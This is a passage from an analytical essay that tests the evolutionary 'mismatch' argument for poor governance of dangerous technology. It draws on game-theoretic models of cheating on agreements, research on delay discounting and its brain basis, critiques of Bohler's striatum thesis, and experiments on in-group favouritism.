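Defenders of the mismatch argument can reply that many of the traits that matter for the future, such as the bias towards the near term, don't depend on whether people feel threatened. People who felt safer might treat foreigners better but remain just as short-sighted. Persson and Savulescu add that favouritism towards family and friends thrives among the rich as well as the starving, because the greatest power and the highest status are scarce however rich a society becomes.

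Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, add that the water flea is a misleading model even for hostility. A flea that has grown armour keeps it even in safe water, whereas human hostility, they argue, is more like a disposition that lies dormant in peaceful times and becomes active again when a threat appears. Even if people stop fearing a foreign country, they may value its people only as trading partners and still not care about anyone with nothing to offer them, including future generations. Persson and Savulescu also deny believing that moral attitudes resist cultural influence, which softens their 2017 claim that rational persuasion can barely affect some traits.

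Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it needs favourable conditions. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, also objects that it will then be missing in the poor and violent places that need it most. Dangerous technology poses a similar problem, because rivals most need an agreement in a crisis, when each has good reason to see the other as a threat.

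Buchanan and Powell reply that criminal law, liability law and markets give short-sighted people selfish reasons to consider later consequences, and that some constitutions contain features meant to curb short-term thinking. A factory owner who expects to be sued in ten years has a reason to repair a leak now, even if he cares little about the neighbours. Persson and Savulescu agree that punishment works this way, but their best point is still that such laws first need support from voters who care little about the remote future.

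Sauer's article suggests that institutions can get around this problem by not relying on benevolence. In a market, millions of strangers help produce something as simple as a pen without having to care about whoever uses it. Elections can lead politicians who want power to show some concern for what the majority wants. Sauer compares this to the growth of knowledge. Human brains have barely changed in 10,000 years, but science has enabled people to discover things that no individual could have worked out alone.

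But markets and elections respond to people who can buy and vote, and future generations can do neither. Persson and Savulescu's objection is therefore most convincing for harms that will come after today's voters have died. It is much weaker for a technology that could injure those voters within a few years, because they don't have to care about future generations to want it controlled.

### Why patient and fair-minded parties still cheat

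Suppose two countries agree to limit a dangerous technology, and each can either keep the agreement or secretly break it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points (the reward, R). If both break it, each gets 1 point (P). If only one breaks it, that country gets 5 points (the temptation, T) and the other gets 0 (S). Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

If the countries play only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Cheating brings 5 points instead of 3 if the other country keeps the agreement, and 1 point instead of 0 if it doesn't. So both cheat and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3. Patience makes no difference, because there is no later round in which restraint could be rewarded. The result is the same even if neither government is prejudiced against foreigners, as long as each simply wants a good result for itself.

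Persson and Savulescu are right that greater altruism could solve the problem, but each government would have to value its rival's gains at more than two thirds of its own, which takes far more than an absence of prejudice. Suppose each country values a point for the other at a fraction w of a point for itself. If the other country keeps the agreement, keeping it too is worth 3 + 3w and cheating is worth 5, so keeping it is better when w is more than two thirds. Above that level, keeping the agreement is also better when the other country cheats.

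Real people often do better than the model predicts. Richerson and colleagues cite experiments in which many people cooperated in anonymous games played only once. They also report that in repeated games with a common fund, some players cheat early on and others then stop contributing, until contributions approach zero. Contributions stabilise when players can punish cheats. Evolved psychology seems to make people somewhat willing to cooperate, but that willingness fades away without sanctions.

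### Patience and detection

Repeated play changes the calculation because a country that cheats today can lose the benefits of cooperation later. Let the discount factor, δ, be the value today of a point in the next round. If δ is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points now. Suppose each country keeps the agreement until it discovers a breach, then stops complying permanently. Let the detection lag, k, be the number of rounds a country can cheat before the other discovers it and responds.

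A country that always keeps the agreement receives R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A country that cheats from the start receives T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k P/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P. Rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

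With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If each country discovers cheating after one round, δ must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes four rounds, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. If a round lasts a month and inspectors come once a year, δ must be at least about 0.94.

The discount factor, δ, also includes the chance that the game continues. If players value the next round at a fraction β of the present one, and the chance of a next round is p, then δ = βp. Impatient countries can sustain an agreement that patient ones can't if their game is more likely to continue and cheating is detected sooner. For example, two perfectly patient countries (β = 1) with a 0.8 chance of another round each time have a δ of 0.8, and they will cheat if detection takes four rounds. Two impatient countries (β = 0.7) with a 0.95 chance of another round have a δ of about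 0.67, which is enough for cooperation if detection takes one round.

Patience matters, then, but faster detection can replace some of it. A country with a δ below 0.5 will still cheat even if its rival responds after a single round. Negotiators can also lower the δ required for cooperation by reducing the temptation to cheat. If T falls from 5 to 4, the required δ with a four-round lag falls from 0.84 to 0.76. Fast-moving technology can make cooperation harder. If either side might gain a permanent lead that ends the need to cooperate, p falls, and even perfectly patient rivals may cheat.

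Cooperation can last when the condition is met, but it may never start, because cheating is still each country's best reply if it expects the other to cheat. Under this strategy, one false alarm would also end the agreement for ever. Cooperation is harder still in larger groups. Richerson and colleagues accept that pairs of self-interested actors can cooperate when they meet repeatedly, but say most formal models cast doubt on the idea that this explains complex societies. With a hundred parties, anyone who punishes one cheat by abandoning the agreement also hurts the other 98. Fining only the cheat avoids this, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found such fines in communities that have managed shared resources for centuries. The model also leaves out time inconsistency, which occurs when a government later wants to break its own plan although its goals haven't changed.

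### Blaming individuals

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein warn that explanations focused on individual minds can do political harm. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), they distinguish between attributing social problems to individual weaknesses (the i-frame) and attributing them to the rules and incentives people live under (the s-frame). Both had long supported nudges, which are policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as reminders and well-chosen default options. They now think this was a mistake, because the effects were disappointingly small and the research drew attention and support away from taxes and regulation. They add that companies opposed to regulation have long encouraged people to see problems in individual terms. The oil company BP, for example, helped to popularise the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

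*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein, had already provided some experimental evidence of this diversion. People were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy, apparently because they hoped for a painless solution. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

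Chater and Loewenstein's warning about behavioural policy also applies to the mismatch argument. If the public blames the Stone Age brain for weak regulation, the companies that lobbied against the rules and the legislators who gave in have an excuse.

Several commentators replied that the contrast is too sharp, because individual and systemic measures often work together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading advocate of nudges, has argued that governments can use nudges as well as taxes and mandates. Others pointed out that people have to accept and obey systemic policies, so psychologists can help design them. This is close to Persson and Savulescu's point about voters. The warning is also about the effects of an explanation, and an explanation that suits polluters can still be true.

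### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest way to compare the effects of psychology and incentives is to change one and hold the other constant. If the same governments keep an agreement when inspectors are present and break it when the inspectors leave, incentives explain the difference, because the governments' psychology hasn't changed. Researchers can test the effect of patience in the same way, by comparing patient and impatient officials who face the same payoffs and risk of discovery.

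A different comparison separates Richerson and Boyd's view from a purely incentive-based one. Researchers would keep the payoffs the same and change only what engages people's loyalty or sense of fairness, such as a shared badge or a chance to talk. Richerson and colleagues cite experiments in which players' success depended on whether they could discuss a game beforehand and promise to cooperate, even though nobody could enforce the promises. They also cite experiments in which people punished cheats in groups they would not meet again. Players who cared only about their own points would have ignored the promises and kept their points instead of spending them on punishment.

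Outside the laboratory, these causes rarely change one at a time. A treaty that brings in inspectors may also build trust, and an official's impatience may reflect an election next spring more than human nature. The strongest evidence for the mismatch argument would be a failure that incentives can't explain, in which the parties could detect cheating at once, expected to deal with each other for decades and stood to gain from restraint within their own lifetimes, but still didn't cooperate.

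## Are human time horizons short by nature?

If people are short-sighted by nature, they should be impatient even in simple private choices, where there is no rival to distrust and no election to win. In decades of research on such choices by psychologists and economists, most people have discounted later rewards to some extent. But the mismatch argument holds only if discounting also stays steep when circumstances change.

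### How researchers measure discounting

An experimenter offers someone a choice between $100 in a year and a smaller sum today, then adjusts the smaller sum until the person finds both equally attractive. If that happens at $60, then $100 in a year is worth $60 to them now. Repeating this for several delays gives a curve that shows how quickly a reward loses value as the delay grows.

The simplest possibility is exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same percentage of its value with each day of delay. But as Talmi and Pine explain in *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (2012), many studies have found that a hyperbolic curve fits people's choices better. Its usual form is

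V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, and k is that person's discount rate. The higher k is, the more impatient the person.

Someone with a k of 0.05 a day who can have $50 now or $60 in ten days will take the $50, because the $60 is worth only 60/(1 + 0.05 × 10), or $40, to them now. If both payments are delayed by a further sixty days, the $50 is worth 50/(1 + 0.05 × 60), or $12.50, and the $60 is worth 60/(1 + 0.05 × 70), or about $13.30, so the same person would rather wait for the $60. They will switch back to the $50 once it is less than thirty days away. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because sixty extra days reduce the value of both payments by the same proportion.

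Someone who expects to switch to the early payment has a reason to restrict their later choices, for instance by asking the payer today to refuse any request for it. The switch is a small case of time inconsistency. Governments use commitment devices, such as independent central banks, to deal with larger cases.

Talmi and Pine also report that the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Someone who applied the one-month rate consistently would have asked for more than $14 quadrillion to wait ten years. People are evidently much more impatient about the coming month than about a month in the distant future. A law that imposes costs from next year might therefore be easier to pass than one that imposes them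 tomorrow, but legislators would be tempted to repeal it as the date approached.

The discount rate also depends on the size of the reward. When Thaler asked about a delay of one year, people discounted $60 at 39% but $4,000 at 29%. So no single number describes how far ahead a person looks, and experiments with small sums may overstate people's impatience about larger rewards.

### One valuation system or two

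In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues, including George Loewenstein, tested the idea that the brain has an impatient system and a patient one. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygen, to scan 14 volunteers as they chose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the delays from none to six weeks. Each volunteer received the money from one randomly selected choice.

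Several brain areas linked to reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was money that day. Areas towards the sides and back of the brain that people use for planning and calculation, such as the lateral prefrontal cortex, were equally active whatever the delay. When volunteers could have had money that day but chose to wait, the planning and calculation areas were more active than the reward areas. McClure and colleagues concluded that short-run impatience comes from the reward areas and long-run patience from the planning and calculation areas. This matches a model in which any delay reduces a reward's value by a fixed share, and each further day reduces it only a little more.

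*Delay discounting without decision-making* provides some support for the idea that human time horizons are short by nature. Volunteers considered rewards without choosing between them, and their medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum responded no differently to rewards 10 days and 100 days away. But since they had no decision to make, they may have ignored the difference.

McClure and colleagues' 2004 results have another explanation. People usually value money today more than money next month, so a brain area that registers how much someone values an option will respond more strongly to money today, even if it isn't specialized for immediate rewards. In *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, Kable and Glimcher (2007) estimated from people's choices how much they valued each delayed sum. They found activity that rose and fell with that value in the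 ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, all of which McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system. On this account, a single system values both immediate and delayed rewards, and people choose whichever they value more.

Calluso, Tosoni and colleagues (2015) described the debate as still open in *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting*. Later evidence has mostly favored the single-system view. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a meta-analysis of brain scans, found that choosing the smaller, sooner reward and valuing a reward highly activate largely the same areas.

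Brain damage offers a stronger test than scans because it can show what happens when an area stops working properly. If the medial prefrontal cortex were a source of impatience, people with damage there should become more patient. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021) compared 12 patients with damage to the lower part of this area with 41 healthy people of similar age and education. They offered hypothetical rewards of about $100 and $2,000 with delays of up to ten years. The healthy group discounted the large reward less steeply than the small one, as people usually do, but the patients discounted both at about the same rate. Compared with the healthy group, the patients were more impatient about the large reward and no different about the small one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the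 area makes people impatient, and fits better with the view that people need it to recognise how much a large future reward is worth.

Ciaramelli and colleagues also asked people to imagine a personal event at the time the later reward was due, such as something they had planned for next year. Both groups became more willing to wait. The patients seemed to benefit slightly less, but there were only 12 of them, too few to tell whether the difference was real.

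Recordings from single neurons are more precise than fMRI but much rarer, since they require electrodes inside the brain. In *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025) recorded 193 neurons in nine people who already had electrodes for the treatment of epilepsy. The patients chose between $10 later and a smaller sum immediately. Before a patient announced a choice, it could be predicted from the activity of 96% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, 75% of those in the amygdala and 68% of those in the hippocampus. Predictions from a single neuron, at its best moment, were right just under 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the neurons in an area raised the accuracy to between 73% and 78%.

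So even a simple choice about $10 involves several brain areas at once. Gill and colleagues also found that activity in the hippocampus, which helps people remember the past and imagine the future, predicted choices better in the more patient participants, while amygdala activity predicted them better in the less patient ones. This finding is tentative because the study had only nine participants. None had electrodes in the striatum, so the study doesn't show what neurons there were doing.

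None of these experiments shows that short horizons are innate. Patient and impatient choices both have causes in the brain, and a brain area that responds to value will respond to whatever a person has learned to value.

### The striatum and the environment

The French science writer Sébastien Bohler, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, makes a much bolder version of the mismatch argument in *Le Bug humain* (2019), attributing the destruction of the environment largely to one part of the brain, the striatum. Worldcrunch's *Saving The Planet Is Really A Question Of Dopamine* presents this small, deep structure as the mechanism behind our propensity to destroy nature. According to Martouzet's (2020) review, also titled *Le bug humain*, the theory is that the striatum drives people to eat, reproduce, gain power, avoid effort and gather information, and rewards them with dopamine. In this account,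 wanting ever more food and other goods helped people survive while these were scarce. Now that they are abundant, people keep consuming, and the reasoning parts of the brain soon tire of resisting.

Munuera and Burguière (2022), in *Can we tackle climate change by behavioral hacking of the dopaminergic system?*, offer a more careful version of the argument. Dopamine neurons fire when a reward is better than expected and fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Once an animal has learned that a signal predicts a reward, the neurons fire at the signal instead. This is how the animal learns which actions bring rewards. Munuera and Burguière cite an experiment in which monkeys saw pictures that predicted juice after different delays, and the dopamine neurons responded less to pictures that predicted longer delays. They argue that such a system can't easily learn to avoid flying, because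 the flight is pleasant today and the warming comes over decades.

The longest delay in the monkey experiment, however, was 16 seconds, far short of a few decades. People also learn about climate change from scientists, rather than by taking flights and waiting to see what happens, and they can act on what they are told. Munuera and Burguière accept that the parts of the brain involved in higher thought can adjust the dopamine system. They even think the system could be "a powerful ally" if policies attached quick rewards to climate-friendly behaviour. This is an argument for better policy design and gives no reason to think that governance must fail.

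If the striatum pushes people towards immediate rewards, as claimed, it should be more active when they choose one. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* found the opposite in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, which was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward. This is probably because they chose to wait only when the later reward was especially attractive. Together with Kable and Glimcher's results, this suggests that the ventral striatum responds to whatever a person values, including things worth waiting for. Its activity can't explain why someone values a new car more than a stable climate.

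Bohler's critics have raised political objections too. Extinction Rebellion's *Debunking myths 3 homo hominis lupus est* (2020) points out that the abundance in question belongs to wealthy Western countries. Everyone has a striatum, so it can't explain why some societies consume so much more than others. Martouzet admires the book but complains that it hardly discusses how individuals become a collective. Only about 30 of its 240 pages deal with remedies, which include mindfulness meditation. Martouzet objects that people can debate together and adopt rules that restrain each of them, however greedy they are individually.

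In the *Le Monde* article *Devant la menace climatique, chaque cerveau est responsable*, Bohler (2022) responds to the criticisms that the theory reduces a complex problem to one biological cause and that it gives people an excuse. To the first, he replies that the prefrontal cortex regulates the striatum, and that upbringing and society can strengthen this control. To the second, he replies that political and economic choices made the striatum a problem by supplying it with mass-produced goods, advertising and cheap energy without setting limits. He wants political action as well as individual restraint. He also says that audiences who hear the theory decide to resist their urges, and that it has shaken even politicians who doubted climate change.

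The reply is reasonable, but it removes most of what made the claim striking. If societies could have set limits and chose not to, the striatum is a background condition and their choices still need explaining. Bohler's impressions of his audiences are also weak evidence of what people do afterwards. Loewenstein and Nick Chater warn that explanations focused on individuals can weaken support for regulation, but it would take a proper experiment to test whether that happens in this case.

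### What makes people more or less patient

Discounting has some features of a fixed trait. Calluso and colleagues cite evidence that a person's discount rate is fairly stable over time and highly heritable. In their own experiment, patterns of connection in the resting brains of 25 people correlated with how steeply they discounted future money when tested about 11 months later. But everyone can become more patient while their ranking from least to most patient stays the same.

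*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (Scholten, Scheres and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 151 experiments that tried to make people more patient and concluded that discounting is "profoundly context dependent and changeable". Imagining future events was one of the most reliable methods and worked in 20 of 24 experiments. But imagining unpleasant events made people less patient, imagining neutral ones had no effect, and the method didn't help people with amnesia. Making people feel more connected to their future selves worked in 10 of 11 experiments. Cognitive behavioural therapy didn't reduce discounting in either of the studies that tried it.

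Some of the experiments are closer to the situation of people in government. In four out of five experiments, people chose more patiently when deciding for a group that included them than when deciding only for themselves. In two others, people became more patient after taking the role of a manager or recalling a time when they had power over someone. An official who decides for others might therefore be more patient at work than at home, although officials also face pressures that these volunteers didn't.

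These findings call for caution because most of the experiments measured patience only once, straight after the intervention, and Scholten and colleagues counted successes without calculating how large the effects were. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) tested a related claim, that recalling happy past events makes people more patient. In their first experiment, with 58 students, it did so by one standard measure of discounting but not by another. In their third, recalling the past had no effect compared with three control conditions, while imagining the future still made people more patient. The main finding about imagining the future has held up better than related claims, but nobody has shown that it can keep a person or a parliament patient for years.

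Apparent impatience can also be a sensible response to unreliable promises. In an experiment by Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2013), a researcher promised 28 children aged three to five better art materials if they waited. Half the children got the materials, and the other half got only an apology. Each child could then earn a second marshmallow by leaving the first uneaten for up to 15 minutes. The children who had received the materials waited about 12 minutes on average, and the others waited about three. Nine of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full time, compared with one of the 14 in the second. The broken promise had given the second group a reason to doubt that another marshmallow would come, but it can't have changed their nature in a few minutes.

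Adults have similar reasons for doubt when money loses its value. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries the same kinds of choices. Participants first chose between about a tenth of a typical household's monthly income now and 10% more in a year, which in the United States meant $500 or $550. Those who took the money now were then offered $600 for waiting and, if they still refused, $750. Other questions covered larger sums, payments instead of gains, and delays that started later. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 19, with higher scores meaning steeper discounting.

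Discounting appeared in every country, with an average score of 10.3. National averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences within countries were far larger than differences between them. People with more assets were generally more patient, except for the very richest. Discounting was slightly steeper in countries with lower national income or greater inequality, and steeper still where inflation was extremely high. Ruggeri, quoted in Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World*, said that even wealthy people were more likely to make short-term decisions in a highly unstable economy.

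Inflation can give people a high score even if they aren't short-sighted. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 a year from now will buy only what about $367 buys today, so even a perfectly patient person would take $500 now instead.

The results partly support both sides. The tendency appears in all 61 countries and weakens with prosperity but does not disappear, so it may well be part of human nature. But Persson and Savulescu treat the bias towards the near future as largely independent of how secure people are, and the links with wealth and inflation count against that. The evidence is only correlational, so patience may instead be the cause, with patient people saving more and patient societies managing their money better. The choices were also hypothetical, most participants volunteered online, and the researchers discarded almost half of the original responses, many for failing an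 attention check or answering too quickly.

### Other apes

Humans can look remarkably far ahead compared with their closest relatives. People save for retirement decades in advance, while even the most patient apes seldom wait more than a few minutes for a reward in experiments.

In experiments by Alexandra Rosati and colleagues (2007), chimpanzees and people chose between two pieces of food immediately and six pieces after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited in 72% of trials and the people in only 19%, though people were more willing to wait when the reward was money. The people were well-fed students with less reason to care about a few extra snacks, so the result doesn't show that chimpanzees are better planners. It does suggest that the ability to wait is older than the human species and that willingness to wait depends heavily on the kind of reward. Human inventions such as money, savings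 accounts and pensions seem to encourage more patience than food does.

### From private money to public policy

Nearly all of this research concerns rewards for the person choosing, over periods of days to years. A few experiments offered hypothetical money after as long as 25 years, but the money would still go to the person choosing. Someone might refuse to pay for climate policy because they are impatient, because they care little about strangers or because they doubt that the policy will work. Researchers can't tell which of these reasons applies from a discount rate measured with money.

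The direction of the error isn't obvious either. People might be less patient about public benefits than about their own, since they won't receive most of them. But governing a dangerous technology is mainly about preventing losses, and many people discount losses less than gains. Ruggeri and colleagues found this asymmetry in 40% of their participants, who would, for example, rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. The losses may also be large, and people tend to be more patient about large gains than small ones, though the evidence for losses is less consistent.

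For a fast-moving technology, the relevant delay may be only a year or two, well within the range of the experiments. People can be impatient even over that period. In Thaler's demonstration, they wanted more than three times as much money to wait a year. But they were deciding about $15, with no legal duties to meet and no colleagues or published forecasts to consult. Experiments in which voters judge long-term policies are closer to the decisions institutions make.

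## Does group loyalty rule out cooperation between groups?

The mismatch argument also depends on in-group favouritism. If people care too little about outsiders, rival countries may fail to agree on limits for a dangerous technology even when the limits would make both safer. Experimenters have found such favouritism in nearly every population they have tested, and it takes little to trigger it. In most experiments, though, it is fairly weak and consists mainly of extra kindness to insiders.

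### How little it takes to make a group

Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues studied the minimum conditions under which people discriminate between groups. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes how they asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess the number of dots on a screen or choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then privately told each teenager which group he was in. They said the groups were based on these answers, but they had assigned them at random. The teenagers divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only each person's code number and group, and could not give any to themselves.

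Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that when participants in experiments awarded points to members of their own group and another group, they cared more about beating the other group than about their own group's total, although fairness influenced them too. One set of options ran from 7 points for an insider and 1 for an outsider, through 13 for each, to 19 for the insider and 25 for the outsider. Choosing the biggest lead over the outsider therefore meant giving up 12 points for the insider. Participants still favoured their own group when the experimenters openly assigned the groups by chance.

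People given only a group label may guess that the experimenter wants them to use it. Tajfel and Turner reply that very few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those who guessed it sometimes acted against it. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) adds that the design removes the things people normally consider when they share money, such as merit, need and past favours. This is a good reason to doubt that the bias is as strong in ordinary life, but it doesn't explain why people favoured their own group when they could have divided the money equally.

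Favoritism may not require groups. In *Group bias and discrimination*, Ramsey describes experiments with Eliane Deschrijver in which participants learned only whether another person's arbitrary choice or coin toss matched their own. No one mentioned groups, yet participants gave more to those who matched (43% more in one type of task). Some of what Tajfel found may therefore be a more general preference for people who seem similar.

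*Mere Membership* (Dunham, 2018) argues that people spontaneously favour a group once they see themselves as members, and that this tendency appears early in childhood. But bias towards an invented group may be a poor guide to real prejudice. *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes in minority and majority race children* (Straka, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) found that children favoured their invented group, but that this bias was unrelated to their racial preferences. The strength of the effect also depends on the setting. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a review in which reminders of loyalty or competition increased discrimination, while reminders of equality reduced it.

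### Helping insiders or harming outsiders

In 2014 Daniel Balliet and colleagues combined the results of 212 experiments on cooperation within and between groups. On average, people cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. If choices follow a bell curve, a random decision about an insider will be more generous than one about an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations when one person gave money to another, and 0.42 when each person's result depended on what both did. People seem to favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to cooperate in return.

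Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested whether people favour their compatriots. Each of 18,411 participants played a prisoner's dilemma with 12 different partners. Both players started with 10 units of money and could give any number to the other, and each unit given doubled in value. If both gave everything, each ended with 20. Some partners were from the participant's own country, some were from another country, and some were of unknown nationality.

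Participants gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The overall effect was d = 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. Most participants made hypothetical choices, but in three countries where the researchers paid some of them, payment made no difference. Comparing what participants gave foreigners with what they gave strangers of unknown nationality helps to test for hostility, because people who disliked foreigners would give them less. Romano and colleagues concluded that participants were favouring compatriots, not trying to disadvantage foreigners, which agrees with Balliet's results.

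Hostility between groups seems to need more encouragement. Textbooks often cite the Robbers Cave experiment, in which two groups of boys at an American summer camp became enemies while competing for prizes. According to Lönnqvist, the archives show that the researchers stirred up the conflict by destroying property and blaming the other group. At an earlier camp, in 1953, the boys resisted attempts to turn them against each other.

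People can even be more aggressive towards insiders than outsiders. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) had people in 51 countries spend money either to seize an opponent's money or to defend their own. Participants spent more on fighting compatriots than on fighting foreigners, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In a separate British sample, people trusted compatriots more in one game and attacked them harder in another. The researchers also reanalysed the 42-country data and found that 48% of participants gave more to compatriots, 32% gave less and 20% treated everyone alike. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, since each person made only a few choices of each kind. These were contests between individuals, so they are weak evidence of how people behave when whole countries fight.

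*People like to share* (University of Cologne, 2026) describes a different sharing game, in which almost 90% of 6,182 participants from 25 countries shared more with compatriots than with foreigners. It isn't obvious why this figure is so much higher than 48%. Participants also gave more to foreigners from culturally similar countries and less to those from countries with which their own had been in conflict. That pattern fits a history of particular conflicts better than a general dislike of outsiders.

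Researchers disagree about whether good government reduces favouritism. Buchanan and Powell's view that security makes people more inclusive suggests that it does, but Romano, Sutter and their colleagues found no relationship between national favouritism and the rule of law, government effectiveness or the prevalence of disease. However, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found stronger favouritism where government was less effective. Their 1,850 participants belonged to invented groups that had just competed for a bonus, and the odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high for insiders as for outsiders. At those odds, someone who was generous to outsiders one time in five would be generous to insiders slightly more than half the time. The recent competition may explain part of this effect.

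Helping insiders can still hurt outsiders when resources are scarce. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup point out, Western countries secured vaccines for their own populations before distributing them to poorer countries. But for an agreement between rivals, it matters whether they are indifferent to each other or hostile. The earlier calculation about two countries tempted to break an agreement assumed that they were indifferent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and detection after one round, they could cooperate if the discount factor, δ, was at least 0.5.

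Ill will raises that threshold. Let w again be the value a country puts on a point for its rival, so that a negative w means it enjoys the rival's losses. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 + 3w a round, mutual cheating is worth 1 + w, and cheating a rival who complies is still worth 5. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (2 − 3w)/(4 − w).

If w is −0.25, δ must be at least 0.65, and if w is −0.5, δ must be at least 0.78. If w is −1, a country cares only about its lead over its rival. It then values mutual restraint no more than mutual cheating, so no amount of patience or inspection can sustain the agreement. Tajfel's participants would have been in this position if they had cared only about the difference between the groups, but an agreement is much easier to sustain when groups simply favour their own members.

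### Did ancestral war link altruism to hostility?

In a 2007 paper, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles offered an evolutionary reason to expect kindness within a group and hostility to outsiders to go together. They simulated small groups whose members were either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). Altruists helped their group even though it left them worse off. Hostile members missed out on the gains that tolerant members made from peaceful dealings with other groups. Only members who were both altruistic and hostile would risk their lives in a war, and groups with more of these "parochial altruists" tended to win and take over the losers' territory.

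In the simulations, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders did well alone, because altruists bore the burden of providing benefits that selfish neighbours shared, and hostile people lost the gains from trade. But the two traits could spread together through victory in war. The simulated populations spent most of their time either with many parochial altruists and frequent wars or with many selfish, tolerant people and peace. People who were both generous and tolerant rarely became common.

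The argument requires frequent war in the distant past. Migliano and Vinicius, in *Hunter-Gatherer Sociality and the Origins of Human Normative Thinking*, note that the clear archaeological evidence of group violence comes from roughly the last 14,000 years, long after modern humans appeared. The lack of clear earlier evidence only weakly suggests peace, because small, mobile groups leave few skeletons. A genetic test they cite is harder to dismiss. Mark Dyble calculated that if Australian foragers had fought as often as the model requires, neighbouring groups would differ genetically about seven times as much as they do.

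Defenders can appeal to culture instead of genes. Richerson (2013), in *Human Cooperation is a Complex Problem with Many Possible Solutions*, also considers low genetic variation between neighbouring groups a problem for genetic explanations, and thinks competition more likely acted on customs, which change faster than genes. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* likewise notes that the link between competition with other groups and cooperation within a group need not be genetic. If that is right, much of people's hostility towards other groups comes from institutions, which can change.

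Modern behaviour only partly fits the model. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found that their more generous participants discriminated more between insiders and outsiders, as one would expect if altruism and parochialism evolved together. But in Romano, Gross and De Dreu's British sample, favouritism in the trust game didn't predict how people treated opponents in the contest.

### What brain scans can show

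Popular accounts of tribalism often mention the amygdala, a brain structure that helps people learn what to fear. In 2004 William Cunningham and colleagues showed 13 white volunteers black and white faces. When a face appeared for only 30 milliseconds, the amygdala responded more strongly to black faces. When it stayed on the screen for about half a second, the difference shrank, and frontal areas involved in self-control became more active. These results don't show that people are born afraid of other races and learn to suppress the fear.

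But the amygdala also responds to rewards, unfamiliar things and other things that seem important, so its activity alone can't show that someone is afraid. A scan of an adult also can't show whether a reaction is innate, since the volunteers had grown up in a society full of racial stereotypes. And the amygdala isn't simply an alarm for outsiders. Sng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies*, combined 66 studies that looked for stronger responses to insiders and found that the areas involved included part of the amygdala, whereas an earlier meta-analysis they discuss had found stronger amygdala responses to outsiders' faces.

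Jay Van Bavel and colleagues tested this more directly in 2008. They assigned volunteers at random to one of two newly created teams, each with black and white members, and gave them a few minutes to learn who belonged to which. During the scan, the amygdala and several other areas already responded more to faces from the volunteer's own team, whatever their race.

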